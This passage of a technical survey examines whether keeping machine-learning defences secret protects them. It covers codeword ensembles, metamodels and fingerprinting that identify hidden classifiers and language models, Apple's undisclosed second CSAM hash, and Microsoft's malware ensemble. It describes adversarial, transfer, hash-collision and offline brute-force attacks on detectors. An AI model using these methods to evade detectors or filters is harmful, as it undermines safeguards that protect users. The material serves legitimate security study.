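On MNIST, a single-step gradient attack could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range. Even for the most vulnerable pair, 1 and 7, the attack flipped only 14% of the members on average. CIFAR-10 was harder to defend. With a stronger attack that takes many gradient steps, the assumption held for most pairs of classes but failed when the attacker tried to get cats, deer or dogs classified as frogs.

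The 2019 work attributes this to the animals' similarity. Shi's thesis, which repeated the test with 40 members and a second attack, suggests almost the opposite, that frogs are so distinctive that each network builds a separate frog detector whichever classes it groups together. If the thesis is right, the random bits of the other classes hardly matter for a change that sets off this detector. If networks build such detectors for many classes, adding classes won't strengthen the defence the way the assumption requires it to. An attacker who only wants some wrong answer can also always target the frog class.

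The ten-class surrogate also makes this a lenient test. Under the threat model, the attacker can instead train random members and look for a change that flips most of them, as Carlini and Wagner did with 32 autoencoders against MagNet. The attacker could even train a member for every way of dividing the ten classes into two groups. There are only 511 ways, because swapping the 0s and 1s makes no difference. That is about four times as many models as the 128 in the MNIST ensemble. For any pair of classes, 256 of the 511 members would put the two in different groups. Shi, Hsu and Bishop argue that the attacker can't try every way of assigning the bits because the number grows exponentially with the number of classes, but it is still small for ten classes. They don't report an attack optimised against random members.

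They tested the complete ensemble against the surrogate-training attack from CleverHans, a public library, with ten epochs of queries instead of the one epoch that the theorem covers. A low threshold kept adversarial accuracy high on both data sets but lowered ordinary accuracy. The ensemble never abstained while the surrogate was training, which helped the attacker, but the attack was otherwise weak. The surrogate had only two fully connected layers, a poor imitation of the residual networks in the CIFAR-10 ensemble, and the attacker took a single gradient step on it.

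The CIFAR-10 ensemble had 32 members, too few for the theorem to give much protection. With a threshold of one eighth, the lemma's limit is about 3 in 10,000 for each query. The theorem multiplies this by the number of queries and the number of members, so it guarantees nothing after about 100 queries. Even with no queries, if an attack failed on half the draws, the theorem would only limit its success to 37% for each target class.

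### Abstention and ordinary accuracy

Adversarial accuracy counts an abstention as correct, so an ensemble that always abstained would score 100%. Ordinary accuracy counts only the right class as correct, so it shows how abstentions hurt honest users. With 100 members and r = 0.1, if each member has a 5% chance of misreading a picture, the ensemble abstains on 2.8% of pictures. If the chance is 10%, it abstains on 55%, and adding members barely changes that.

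The defender therefore has to set r above the members' error rate, while the security bound requires r to be below δ/2. Shi, Hsu and Bishop suggest setting r roughly in proportion to 1/N. With 1,000 classes, r would then be around 0.001, and almost every member would have to classify more than 999 pictures in 1,000 correctly. Nobody has shown that members can learn random divisions of 1,000 classes that well, and MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten classes each.

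Shi considers the scheme incompatible with standard robust training, which raises the members' ordinary error rate and so requires a larger r. Robust training could still be worthwhile, however. By the bound above, if it raises r from 0.10 to 0.15, the defender gains whenever δ rises by more than 0.10. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) gives some reason for optimism, reporting that adversarial training of codeword ensembles works particularly well when the adversarial examples target each binary member separately instead of the whole ensemble.

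### Attacks and extensions

Nobody seems to have published an attack on this exact ensemble, though that may be because few people have studied it. The closest evidence concerns a defence, described in *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), that uses codewords without keeping the code secret. It keeps the codewords far apart so that the attacker has to make a larger change. Before that paper, another team had significantly reduced the defence's robustness with a modified white-box gradient attack. Codewords alone evidently don't stop an attacker who knows the members, so Shi, Hsu and Bishop's ensemble probably depends on keeping its members hidden.

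Theorists have also tried, without using codewords, to limit what queries reveal. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* restates a 2019 result by Gluch and Urbanke, who constructed a defence that can be added to any learning algorithm. The defence adds randomness to make the attacker less certain where the final boundary lies, and it at most doubles the ordinary error rate. The result applies to two-class problems in which a minimum distance separates the classes, which may not be true of real pictures.

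Shi's thesis also addresses the need for a trusted server, since anyone who runs the server or breaks into it can read the members and the code. A possible remedy is cryptographic obfuscation, which turns a program into a form that anyone can run without learning anything except its outputs. Shi obfuscated a simple function that somewhat resembles an ensemble's vote. It checks whether a string of bits matches a secret pattern in which some positions accept either value. For example, the pattern 00∗11 accepts 00011 and 00111.

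The published program contains two values for each position, one for a 0 and one for a 1. The values for bits that fit the pattern lie on a secret polynomial that equals zero at zero, and the others are random. To test a string, the user takes the value for each of its bits and calculates the polynomial's value at zero from them. The result is zero if every bit fits, and almost never zero otherwise. The program gives the values only as exponents in a group where recovering an exponent is hard, which stops an attacker from reconstructing the polynomial. The security proof covers randomly chosen patterns with at most 75% free positions, and attackers who use only the group's own operations.

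The codeword ensemble would need a function that accepts any string with fewer than M·r errors, wherever they fall, and pattern matching doesn't provide one. Even with such a function, obfuscating that step would hide only the codewords. An intruder on the server could still read the M trained members, calculate their gradients, and show each one a few labelled pictures to find out which classes it groups together.

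## Guessing from outside whether a model is an ensemble (2018)

Shi, Hsu and Bishop tried to prove that an ensemble's answers reveal almost nothing about any one member. Ordinary classifiers have no such proof, and their answers may reveal a good deal about how they were built, perhaps including whether one network or several produce the answers. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017), presented at a conference in 2018, tested this. The researchers trained thousands of digit classifiers whose construction they knew, then trained another network, the metamodel, to guess a classifier's construction from its answers alone.

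### Eleven thousand digit classifiers

All the classifiers sort MNIST digits and follow the same basic plan, with convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. Oh and colleagues varied twelve attributes. Eight describe the architecture:

- the activation function, which transforms each unit's output
- dropout, which switches off random units during training
- max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region
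- the size of the convolutional window
- the number of convolutional layers
- the number of fully connected layers
- the number of parameters
- whether the classifier is an ensemble

The other four are the training algorithm, the number of pictures per training step, the part of MNIST used for training, and the size of that part.

Excluding ensembles, the attributes can be combined in 18,144 ways. Oh and colleagues trained 10,000 networks drawn at random from these, using 40 days of GPU time, and kept the 8,582 that reached at least 98% accuracy. They then made 2,700 ensembles by grouping networks that shared every attribute and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training pictures. This brought the total to 11,282 classifiers. Few combinations can have been drawn more than twice, so most of the ensembles probably had only two members.

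The basic version of the method works as follows:

1. Choose 100 digit pictures at random and use the same ones, in the same order, throughout.
2. Submit them to 5,000 of the classifiers. Each answer consists of ten probabilities, one per digit, so each classifier yields 1,000 numbers.
3. Train the metamodel to predict all twelve attributes from those numbers.
4. Submit the same pictures to a classifier that the metamodel has never seen, and read off its predictions.

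Oh and colleagues tested the metamodel on 1,000 other classifiers. They also tried giving it less information and replacing the digit pictures with crafted ones. They crafted each picture by adjusting its pixels until the answers differed as much as possible between, say, networks with and without max pooling. This used gradients from their own classifiers but none from the target. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses, averaged over the possible values of each attribute. A metamodel that always guessed "single network" would therefore score 50% on the ensemble question, even though most of the classifiers are single networks.

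| Information from the target | All twelve attributes | Ensemble or not | Dropout | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (chance) | 34.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 100 answers, probabilities | 73.4 | 54.0 | 94.6 | 94.9 |
| 100 answers, digits ranked by likelihood | 69.7 | 62.4 | 93.8 | 90.8 |
| 100 answers, least likely digit only | 54.4 | 52.8 | 80.0 | 73.6 |
| 100 answers, top label only | 39.5 | 50.0 | 56.9 | 58.8 |
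| One crafted picture, top label only | 52.7 | 46.5 | 77.0 | 94.8 |
| 100 crafted pictures, scores | 80.1 | 60.2 | 95.8 | 99.5 |

When a classifier returned probabilities, the metamodel detected dropout and max pooling about 95% of the time. 90% of the time, it also identified which of seven parts of MNIST the classifier had trained on, compared with 14% by guessing. Top labels alone revealed little because every classifier was at least 98% accurate, so they nearly all gave the same labels to ordinary digits. But a service that returns only labels can still leak such details, since a single crafted picture was enough to detect max pooling 94.8% of the time.

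Whether the classifier was an ensemble was among the hardest attributes to guess. If about a quarter of the 1,000 test classifiers were ensembles, as in the whole collection, the standard error of the score is about two percentage points. The 54.0% from probabilities is then barely distinguishable from guessing, while the 62.4% from rankings and the 60.2% from crafted pictures are clearly better. Oddly, rankings did better than probabilities, even though anyone who has the probabilities can work out the ranking. A better metamodel could presumably have done at least as well with the probabilities.

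Even 62.4% accuracy wouldn't help an attacker much. If the metamodel is equally accurate on ensembles and single networks, and a quarter of the classifiers are ensembles, only about one in three of its "ensemble" predictions is correct.

### Why a hidden ensemble gains little from this

These results apply to ensembles whose members have the same architecture and training data. Combining two such networks probably gives answers much like those of one slightly better network. An ensemble of a neural network and a decision forest might be easier to detect, but Oh and colleagues didn't test one. Some ensembles would also be detectable without a metamodel because of their voting rule. If a service only returns probabilities of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, it is probably reporting the vote shares of five equally weighted members.

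Learning that a classifier is an ensemble also gives an attacker only one bit, while identifying five members from a public pool and their vote threshold takes about 16 bits. But query and transfer attacks can succeed without any of this information. The metamodel was good at recovering the attributes that an ensemble's members share, such as dropout, max pooling and training data. An attacker would copy these attributes when training a surrogate, whether the target has one member or five. Even if the 54.0% were evidence that the ensemble was well hidden, whether a classifier is an ensemble is the attribute that matters least to such an attacker.

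How much the other attributes matter is a separate question, which Oh and colleagues examined with 19 public ImageNet classifiers from five families of architectures. From the probabilities for 100 pictures, the metamodel picked the right family 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. They then attacked each classifier with adversarial examples built on other models, and measured how often it gave a wrong label:

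| What the attacker knows | Models used to build the examples | Wrong labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model | That model | 100.0 |
| The family | Others in the family | 86.2 |
| The metamodel's guess at the family | Models in the guessed family | 85.7 |
| Nothing | One model from each family | 82.2 |

On average, guessing the family correctly raised the error rate by only 3.5 percentage points over knowing nothing and using a model from every family, but the difference varied widely by target. Against ResNets, examples built within the family caused 87% errors, compared with 75% for examples built on all five families. Against SqueezeNets, the mixed examples did better, with 70% against 64%. An attacker who relies on a single wrong family does much worse. Examples built on VGG networks caused DenseNets to misclassify only 52% of pictures, and DenseNets already misclassified 29% of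 unaltered pictures. Hiding the architecture therefore hinders an attacker with one surrogate family much more than one who covers several. These targets were single models, so the experiment doesn't show how much an attacker would gain from knowing the families in a mixed ensemble.

### An attacker without the training data

The MNIST metamodel had a large advantage because its 5,000 practice classifiers had trained on the same collection of digits as the targets. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) removed that advantage in *DREAM*. They trained the same kind of metamodel on classifiers that had learned from cartoons and used it to guess the attributes of other classifiers. It was right about 80% of the time when the targets had also trained on cartoons, but only about 40% of the time, close to chance, when they had trained on photographs or sketches.

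Their own method, DREAM, assumes that the attacker sees the target's probabilities but otherwise knows only which classes it can return. The attacker collects pictures of those classes in several styles and trains thousands of classifiers on each style. A generator network converts the classifiers' answers into features. Discriminator networks learn to predict from these features which style a classifier was trained on, while the generator learns to make those predictions fail. The features should then reflect the architecture and training method more than the pictures, and the metamodel uses them to make its guesses.

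In seven tests, each with a style of picture or digit that the attacker had not trained on, DREAM guessed nine attributes correctly 48% to 57% of the time on average, compared with 43% to 50% for a version of the older method and 39.8% by chance. So the attacker can still learn something without the training data, but much less than the 2018 results suggested. DREAM's nine attributes do not include whether the target is an ensemble. The metamodel could barely guess that even with the right training data, so there is little reason to expect that DREAM could.

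A poor guess can still help an attacker copy a model. Li, Yu and colleagues used an existing method to train copies of a digit classifier with 86.4% accuracy. A copy with a random architecture reached 45.9% accuracy, one with the architecture inferred by DREAM reached 62.8%, and one with the true architecture reached 68.5%. An attacker could use the better copy as a surrogate, though the experiment measured the copies' accuracy and not how well attacks transferred from them.

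### Identifying the language model behind an interface

Since 2025, much of this work has moved from classifiers to large language models. Many services don't disclose which model they run, and some resellers run a cheaper model than the one they advertise. The candidates are usually public models, so an investigator can query each one directly instead of training thousands of imitations. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) reports that answers to follow-up questions often distinguish models of different sizes within the same family almost perfectly.

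The simplest recent method needs only one-word answers. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked 94 models questions such as "Name a sound" and "Name a poet", usually eight times each, and counted the answers. To identify an unknown model, he scores each candidate by how likely it was to give the answers received. For a question with V different answers across all models, the probability that a candidate gives a particular answer is estimated as

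(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V),

where N is the number of times the candidate was asked and n the number of times it gave that answer. Suppose one model answered "petrichor" six times out of eight when asked to name a smell, another never did, and V is 20. The estimates are 6.1/10 and 0.1/10, so a single "petrichor" makes the first model 61 times as likely as the second. The score adds up the logarithms of these estimates over all the answers.

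From forty answers, the method identified the exact model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance. A secret choice among 94 public models amounts to about 6.6 bits of information, which an investigator can recover for a few cents. Operators can add a system prompt (hidden instructions that precede the user's text), and even a one-line prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. But with 31 questions asked four times each, the method was still right 91% to 94% of the time. Parikh then checked 96 services offered through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many providers. Ninety-two matched the model they advertised. One, sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, produced answers like those of Google's Gemma 4 and gave that name when asked what model it was.

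Longer and more elaborate system prompts make fixed questions less reliable for identifying the model behind a service. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) therefore ask the service a question that suits its purpose, give the beginning of its answer to each candidate model, and compare the candidates' continuations with the rest of the answer. They also compare answers to the original question and to a follow-up. With 27 candidates and 18 system prompts, the method ranked the right model first 80.6% of the time, compared with 36.6% for LLMmap, an earlier method with eight fixed queries. Li, Zhang and Meng argue that hiding a model's identity doesn't necessarily stop attacks tailored to that model, because the attacker can work out the identity first.

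A service can leak information about its model through more than the wording of its answers. Text models process text in short pieces called tokens, and services bill by the token, so the bill can show how a model splits up a message. This evidence is easy to overrate. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a test that was perfect on the data used to develop it, but on fresh data it could judge only half the pairs of models, and among those it detected only half the related pairs. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, found that the software and hardware running a model also leave recognisable traces in its text, through small differences in rounding and calculation. They consider these traces fundamentally hard to remove. The choice of model would therefore be hard to use as the kind of secret Carlini and colleagues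 require, one that queries can't extract.

### Several models behind one name

These methods mostly assume a single model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) compared 165 models by their one-word answers but deliberately left out services that route requests among models or combine several agents. Li, Zhang and Meng assume that the hidden model stays the same during the test.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, come closest to the question of whether there is more than one model. They consider a service that sends a share ε of its requests to a cheaper model and the rest to the advertised one. Their method, IRIS, asks for random digits or strings, because each model has its own habits when it tries to be random. From answers whose source they know, they train a classifier to recognise answers that are untypical of the advertised model, which they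 call tells. If the advertised model produces tells at rate α, the substitute at rate q and the service at rate f, then

ε = (f − α)/(q − α).

With α = 2%, q = 62% and f = 20%, the substitute is handling 30% of the requests.

Zhang and colleagues simulated such services by mixing real answers from 17 models. With 80 queries, they detected a 30% share in 85% of cases on average, with false alarms in 1.7%. In a separate measurement, shares of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% took roughly 64, 32, 16 and 8 queries to detect. The 85% average covers only the 218 of 272 model pairs that were different enough. The other 54 were mostly pairs of closely related models. When models' answers have no distinctive features, halving the share roughly quadruples the number of queries needed. The method also needs a trusted copy of the advertised model to compare against.

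A random ensemble that lets one member answer each call produces the same kind of mixture. The mixture is even easier to detect in an image classifier. The random pair of Pinot and colleagues can label the same picture differently on repeated calls, which a fixed classifier never does. An ensemble that votes on every call produces no mixture, because all the members contribute to every answer, so IRIS's formula doesn't apply.

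Among the language models, mixtures of closely related ones were the hardest to detect. The digit experiment can't show whether this also holds for ensembles that vote, because the members of each ensemble had identical attributes. If it does, the ensembles that are easiest to hide may benefit least from being hidden, because similar members are more likely to share weaknesses, as MagNet's autoencoders did.

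## Apple's undisclosed second image hash (2021)

In August 2021, Apple announced a system to find known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among photos uploaded to iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. Two programs would have to flag a picture before anyone at Apple looked at it. The first, NeuralHash, would run on the phone, where researchers could inspect it. The second would run on Apple's servers, and Apple did not disclose how it worked. Together they form an ensemble with one public and one secret member, and a voting rule that requires both to flag the picture. Every method for identifying a hidden model requires access to its outputs, and this system would have given none to the people whose pictures it checked.

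### Perceptual hashing

A hash function turns a file into a short code of fixed length. Changing a single pixel of a picture gives an entirely different cryptographic hash, so it matches only exact copies. A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like, so a resized or recompressed copy should get the same or a similar code. In an example from Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), a colour photo and its black-and-white version have the same NeuralHash. A service can therefore look for known pictures by comparing codes, without holding the pictures.

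Most online services that scan for CSAM use PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009. PhotoDNA gives altered copies of an image similar codes, and the service counts two codes as a match if they are close enough. Apple's NeuralHash uses a neural network and aims to give altered copies exactly the same code, which suits the cryptography Apple built around it.

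A NeuralHash code has 96 bits, so there are about 8 × 10²⁸ codes. There are vastly more possible pictures, so some must share a code, which is called a collision. Cryptographic hashes have collisions too, but an attacker has to search for one without knowing whether a guess is close. A perceptual hash changes gradually as the picture changes, so an attacker who can run the function can see whether an altered picture is getting closer to a chosen code. Query attacks on classifiers use the same kind of feedback.

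NeuralHash and the list of known codes together sort pictures into "on the list" and "not on the list", and an attacker can try to cause sorting errors as with any other classifier. Apple objected to calling NeuralHash itself a machine-learning classifier, because nobody had trained it on CSAM and it could only detect whether two pictures were versions of the same one.

### From the phone to the reviewer

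Apple (2021) described the whole process in a review of the system's security:

1. Child safety organisations compute the hashes of known pictures. Apple keeps only the hashes that at least two organisations under different governments have supplied, encrypts them with a secret key, and ships the encrypted list as part of the phone's operating system.
2. When a user uploads a photo to iCloud Photos, the phone computes its NeuralHash and attaches an encrypted "safety voucher". The voucher records whether the photo matched the list, but the phone cannot read the result.
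3. Apple's servers can open the vouchers of matching photos only after the account passes a threshold, which Apple expected to set at 30 matches. Each voucher then yields a low-resolution version of the photo.
4. The servers check these versions against the known material with the second, undisclosed perceptual hash.
5. If the second hash confirms the finding, human reviewers look at the low-resolution versions. If they also confirm it, Apple disables the account and reports it to a child safety organisation, which in the United States is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

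The threshold would rely on cryptography as well as Apple's restraint. Each matching photo would supply one share of a decryption key, and too few shares would reveal nothing about the key. Phones would also send some dummy vouchers to keep Apple from counting an account's matches below the threshold.

To choose the threshold, Apple ran NeuralHash on 100 million ordinary photographs and found three false matches with NCMEC's list. It assumed a much worse rate of one in a million and set the threshold at 30 matches, to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. At the assumed rate, an account would need about six million photos to reach that chance. This calculation treats the errors in one person's library as independent, the same assumption that makes a majority vote look accurate.

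It also covers only accidental matches. Someone who could run NeuralHash might alter harmless pictures until they matched entries on the list, then get them into another person's account. The threshold does little against this, because making 30 such pictures takes at most about 30 times as much work as making one. Apple added the second hash to reject pictures altered this way.

The second hash can only do this if it fails on different pictures from the first. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a blog post from the same month, shows how two hashes can look different and still fail on the same pictures. If the second hash only scrambled the first one's code, the two codes for any picture would look unrelated, but every pair of pictures that collided under the first hash would also collide under the second. MagNet's autoencoders had a similar problem.

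Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* adds that the second hash must also be secret, since an attacker who had both hashes could search for an image that matched under both. Requiring both to match would then hardly protect anyone.

### The public hash fails within days

Apple did not mention the second hash in its first announcement and published the details about a week later. They became important within days, when a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar found NeuralHash in iOS 14.3, an iPhone operating system already in use, and rebuilt it to run on ordinary computers. Another researcher, Cory Cornelius, soon produced two different pictures with the same NeuralHash.

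According to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version*, Apple told the news site Motherboard that Ygvar had rebuilt a generic version of NeuralHash, not the one it would use for iCloud Photos. Apple added that if an account passed the threshold, a second, private algorithm on its servers would check it, and then human reviewers would. 9to5Mac reported that Apple also said it had never intended NeuralHash to be secret. Apple would have struggled to keep it secret anyway, because it planned to ship the code on every iPhone and had invited researchers to confirm that the code worked as described.

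Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too. Another researcher, Nicholas Weaver, thought an attacker could use collisions only to annoy Apple's reviewers until Apple filtered out the false matches. To cause false matches, the attacker would also need codes from NCMEC's list, which Apple had encrypted, and would have to make more than 30 altered pictures. The reviewers would see that these were harmless.

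### What became of the plan

Apple never launched the system, so there is no record of how well the second hash would have worked. In September 2021 it postponed the plan so it could collect more views and make improvements. In December 2022 it dropped the plan, telling Wired that "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data" (quoted in Gizmodo).

Apple gave fuller reasons in 2023. According to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023), Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning could create new openings for data thieves and lead to bulk surveillance. He also expected it to create a desire to search other encrypted messaging systems. These objections apply to any scanning of private photos, so the collisions and the secrecy of the second hash may have played little part in the decision.

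After Apple dropped the plan, two people shown in the abuse images sued on behalf of a class of 2,680, arguing that Apple should have used available technology to find the material. The Straits Times' *Apple wins dismissal of lawsuit over child sexual abuse material on iCloud* reports that Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case in July 2026 under Section 230, a US law that broadly shields online services from liability for what their users post. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM* (2026) quotes her view that if lawmakers want companies to act, they must pass a law requiring it. The court did not have to decide whether Apple's design would have worked.

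### A secret that gives no answers

This system would have returned nothing that a query attack could use. The phone could not read its own vouchers, and Apple's servers would not have sent back any results, so the only visible event would have been a disabled account.

Even that event would not have helped an attacker study the second hash with harmless pictures. Suppose the attacker uploads more than 30 such pictures that match under NeuralHash to a test account. If the second hash accepts them, the reviewers see that they are harmless and take no action, so the attacker sees the same result as if the hash had rejected them. As long as the reviewers make no mistakes, the attacker learns nothing about the second hash, however many accounts they use. Of the secrets in the cases so far, this one comes closest to passing the test that queries should reveal nothing about it.

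The protection comes from where Apple placed the hash, not from the hash's quality. Apple's system could keep its results hidden because it did not block uploads or label photos. A spam filter or malware detector has to act on each result immediately, and the attacker can often see what it did.

The second hash would also have been fairly easy to replace. Educated Guesswork points out that Apple could switch to a different hash without changing any phone's software, though the child safety organisations would have to recompute the codes for their whole collections. By contrast, changing the key that encrypts the list on the phones would require a new version of the operating system.

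The secret could still leak through the people who hold it. Apple does not have the known pictures, so child safety organisations in at least two countries would probably have to run the second hash themselves. Kerckhoffs worried about secrets that many officers share, and PhotoDNA illustrates the risk. Microsoft has never published the algorithm, but *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel) reports that several leaks have let outsiders run it.

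A transfer attack also remains possible, because a picture altered to match under publicly known hashes might match under the hidden one if Apple built it similarly. Educated Guesswork speculated that the second hash had a structure similar to NeuralHash's but used different features, and could not check. An attacker could not check either, and a picture that matched under both hashes would still reach a human reviewer, the main protection against false reports to the police. Keeping the second hash secret therefore mainly saved reviewers' time and protected the privacy of people whose harmless photos would otherwise have reached them.

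### What outsiders could not check

Keeping the second hash secret from attackers also keeps it secret from everyone else. Apple wrote that users should not have to trust Apple, or any other single organisation, to be confident that the system worked as advertised. It offered several ways to check the part that ran on the phone. Researchers could inspect the code. Apple would publish a short code, called a root hash, that identified the encrypted list, so users could confirm their phone held the same list as everyone else's. An auditor could verify that Apple had built the list only from entries the organisations supplied. None of these measures covered the second hash.

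A defender of Apple could answer that the second hash cannot accuse anyone. It only removes matches, so if it worked badly, the worst result would be more pictures for the reviewers to reject. This is true as long as Apple uses the hash as described, but Educated Guesswork describes a way to misuse it that users would be unable to see:

- Apple puts the entries that every country wants into one worldwide list. All phones hold the same list and show the same root hash, so they pass the public check.
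- On the server, Apple compares each person's matches, by means of the second hash, with a list for that person's country only, and discards the rest.

The system would then search for different pictures in different countries while its public part stayed identical everywhere. Apple's rule that two organisations must supply each entry would make this harder, but two governments could agree to add each other's pictures. Apple's reviewers would also have to cooperate, and the company promised to refuse such requests, but outsiders could not have checked whether it kept that promise.

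A hash that works well on its stated task may also have a hidden one. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) trained a perceptual hash to recognise both copies of pictures and one person's face. It identified that person 67% of the time and was no worse at its stated task, so testing that task would not have exposed the hidden one. Adding a single picture to the list used for matching was enough to switch on the hidden function. The researchers built their own hash and had no evidence that Apple's did this. In Apple's design, the danger would lie mostly in NeuralHash, since the second hash is applied only to pictures that NeuralHash has already matched. But other researchers could obtain and study NeuralHash, whereas the second hash was undisclosed.

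*On Apple, Privacy, and Device Control* (Caudill, 2021) notes that CSAM scanning has long depended on this kind of secrecy. Microsoft does not disclose PhotoDNA's details, NCMEC shares its lists only with trusted partners, and companies such as Dropbox reveal almost nothing about how they scan. Criminals could use the lists to find out which pictures the authorities know about, but keeping them secret means the public has to trust NCMEC not to add anything else. Caudill criticised Apple for explaining too little about how NeuralHash might fail, but credited it with disclosing more than most.

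Apple could have met some of these objections without disclosing the second hash. Educated Guesswork suggested publishing statistics on how often the two hashes wrongly agree. That would have let outsiders judge whether the hashes were independent, though they would still have relied on Apple to measure this honestly. It would not have satisfied critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Fortune (2021) reported that Apple's promise of an auditor did not reassure privacy advocates, because they thought the approach itself undermined encryption.

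The lack of known attacks is also a practical argument that the secrecy has worked. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) concedes that current perceptual hashes are widely vulnerable to adversarial attacks, but reports no known real attack on a deployed system in more than ten years of use. This is some evidence that such attacks are rare, although an operator may never notice a successful attack, and a secretive one may not report those it does notice.

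### The independent test of 2026

Critics also worry about errors that occur without an attacker. For a paper at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, cryptographers at KU Leuven, tested NeuralHash and PhotoDNA on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. They left the originals unaltered in one part of the test and checked which photos had identical or nearly identical hashes. Both functions matched pictures of different people and missed many pairs they should have matched. Neither produced a false match on pictures without people.

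The error rates were far worse than the official claims. The European Commission had told the European Parliament that PhotoDNA wrongly matched at most one picture in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this figure to a 2019 report by Farid, PhotoDNA's co-developer, which doesn't explain how he arrived at it. They knew of no rigorous independent test confirming it. Apple reproduced all their results for NeuralHash and told them it was looking for solutions, and Microsoft began discussing PhotoDNA with them.

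These results do not show how many innocent people either system would flag. The study compared photos with one another, whereas a real system compares them with a list of known material, and a photo is more likely to match something the more pictures it is compared with. Celebrity portraits may also behave differently from the pictures on NCMEC's list, which the two researchers could not access. They acknowledge that a threshold of 30 matches and a human review can greatly reduce false reports.

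But the study weakens the calculation behind that threshold. Apple's figure of one in a trillion depends on false matches being independent. NeuralHash spreads photos of faces less evenly over the possible codes than other photos, so false matches may cluster in a library full of pictures of the same few people. The study did not measure false matches within single accounts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

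Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel needed copies of NeuralHash and PhotoDNA that they could run, but did not need to know how either function worked. They extracted NeuralHash from an iPhone and used leaked code for PhotoDNA. They could not have tested Apple's second hash this way, because it was to run only on servers that returned no results.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel call for companies to publish both the design of perceptual hashes and the procedures for testing them, especially as these functions are already in use. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, and a new version appeared on Macs in early 2024, but Apple has not disclosed its purpose. The researchers consider it a much harder open problem to design a perceptual hash that withstands an attacker who knows how it works. Any system that scans pictures on people's own devices would need such a hash, because its designers cannot keep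 the hash secret.

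## Two production malware detectors: Microsoft (2018) and Google (2025)

Apple never launched its hidden second hash, but Microsoft and Google both run malware detectors that rely partly on what attackers can't see. Microsoft combines many models, most on its own servers. Gmail passes attachments to specialised scanners, and one of the models that chose the scanner was identical to a publicly downloadable model.

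### Microsoft's nine members

*Protecting the Protector, Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (Parikh, Treit and Stewart, 2018), presented at the Black Hat security conference, describes Microsoft's system. Windows Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, first checks a file with small models on the user's computer. If their results are inconclusive, the program sends a description of the file to Microsoft's servers, where larger models examine it. The servers can also request the file itself and run it on an isolated machine to see what it does, a step called detonation.

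The slides list nine members of the server ensemble, each with its own evidence. Three of them use a fuzzy hash, a code that stays similar when a file changes slightly.

| What the member examines | Type of model | Features (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of Windows program files | Decision trees | 10,000 |
| Attributes defined by Microsoft's researchers | Decision trees | 190,000 |
| Behaviour | Decision trees | 6 million |
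| One kind of fuzzy hash | Random forest | 512 |
| Another kind of fuzzy hash | Linear | 10 million |
| Static, dynamic and contextual attributes | Linear | 16 million |
| Researchers' attributes and a fuzzy hash | Linear | 12 million |
| Simulated execution of the file | Neural network | 150,000 |
| Detonation | Neural network | 10 million |

Parikh and colleagues also varied the training data and settings. Some classifiers learn to recognise malware, others clean files or a single file type.

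A second-level model learns from labelled files how to combine the members' outputs, a method called stacking, so the members don't vote. The outputs it receives can be either yes-or-no classifications or probabilities. Many members produce no output for a given file, since a PDF classifier can't classify a script, so the team adds inputs that record which outputs are missing.

A small attack on targets in central and western Canada, mostly businesses, shows why stacking can beat a vote. Three members gave one malicious file probabilities of 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08 of being malware, while the member that uses the researchers' attributes gave it 0.99. A majority vote would have let the file through, and the average of the four is only 0.30. Microsoft ran several stacked ensembles side by side, which gave 0.27, 0.84 and 0.91, and the last was high enough to classify the file as malware.

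The secret ensemble was one of several layers of defense. Ensembles made 12% of the blocks in Microsoft's cloud at the time, and other methods made the rest.

### What Microsoft hid

Besides the details in the table above, Microsoft disclosed in *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) that its servers by default let a file run if its probability of being malware is below 90%. Microsoft didn't disclose the trained models, the exact features or the training data.

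Where a model runs matters at least as much as what Microsoft discloses about it. The models on users' computers work without an internet connection, so an attacker can install Windows, disconnect it and try variants of a file until one passes. Parikh and colleagues call this a silent brute-force attack, because Microsoft never sees the failed attempts. To test a file against the server models, an attacker has to show it to Microsoft. The models on users' computers are still useful. According to Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018), one of them, an ensemble of decision trees, caught an outbreak of the Emotet malware on 3 February 2018.

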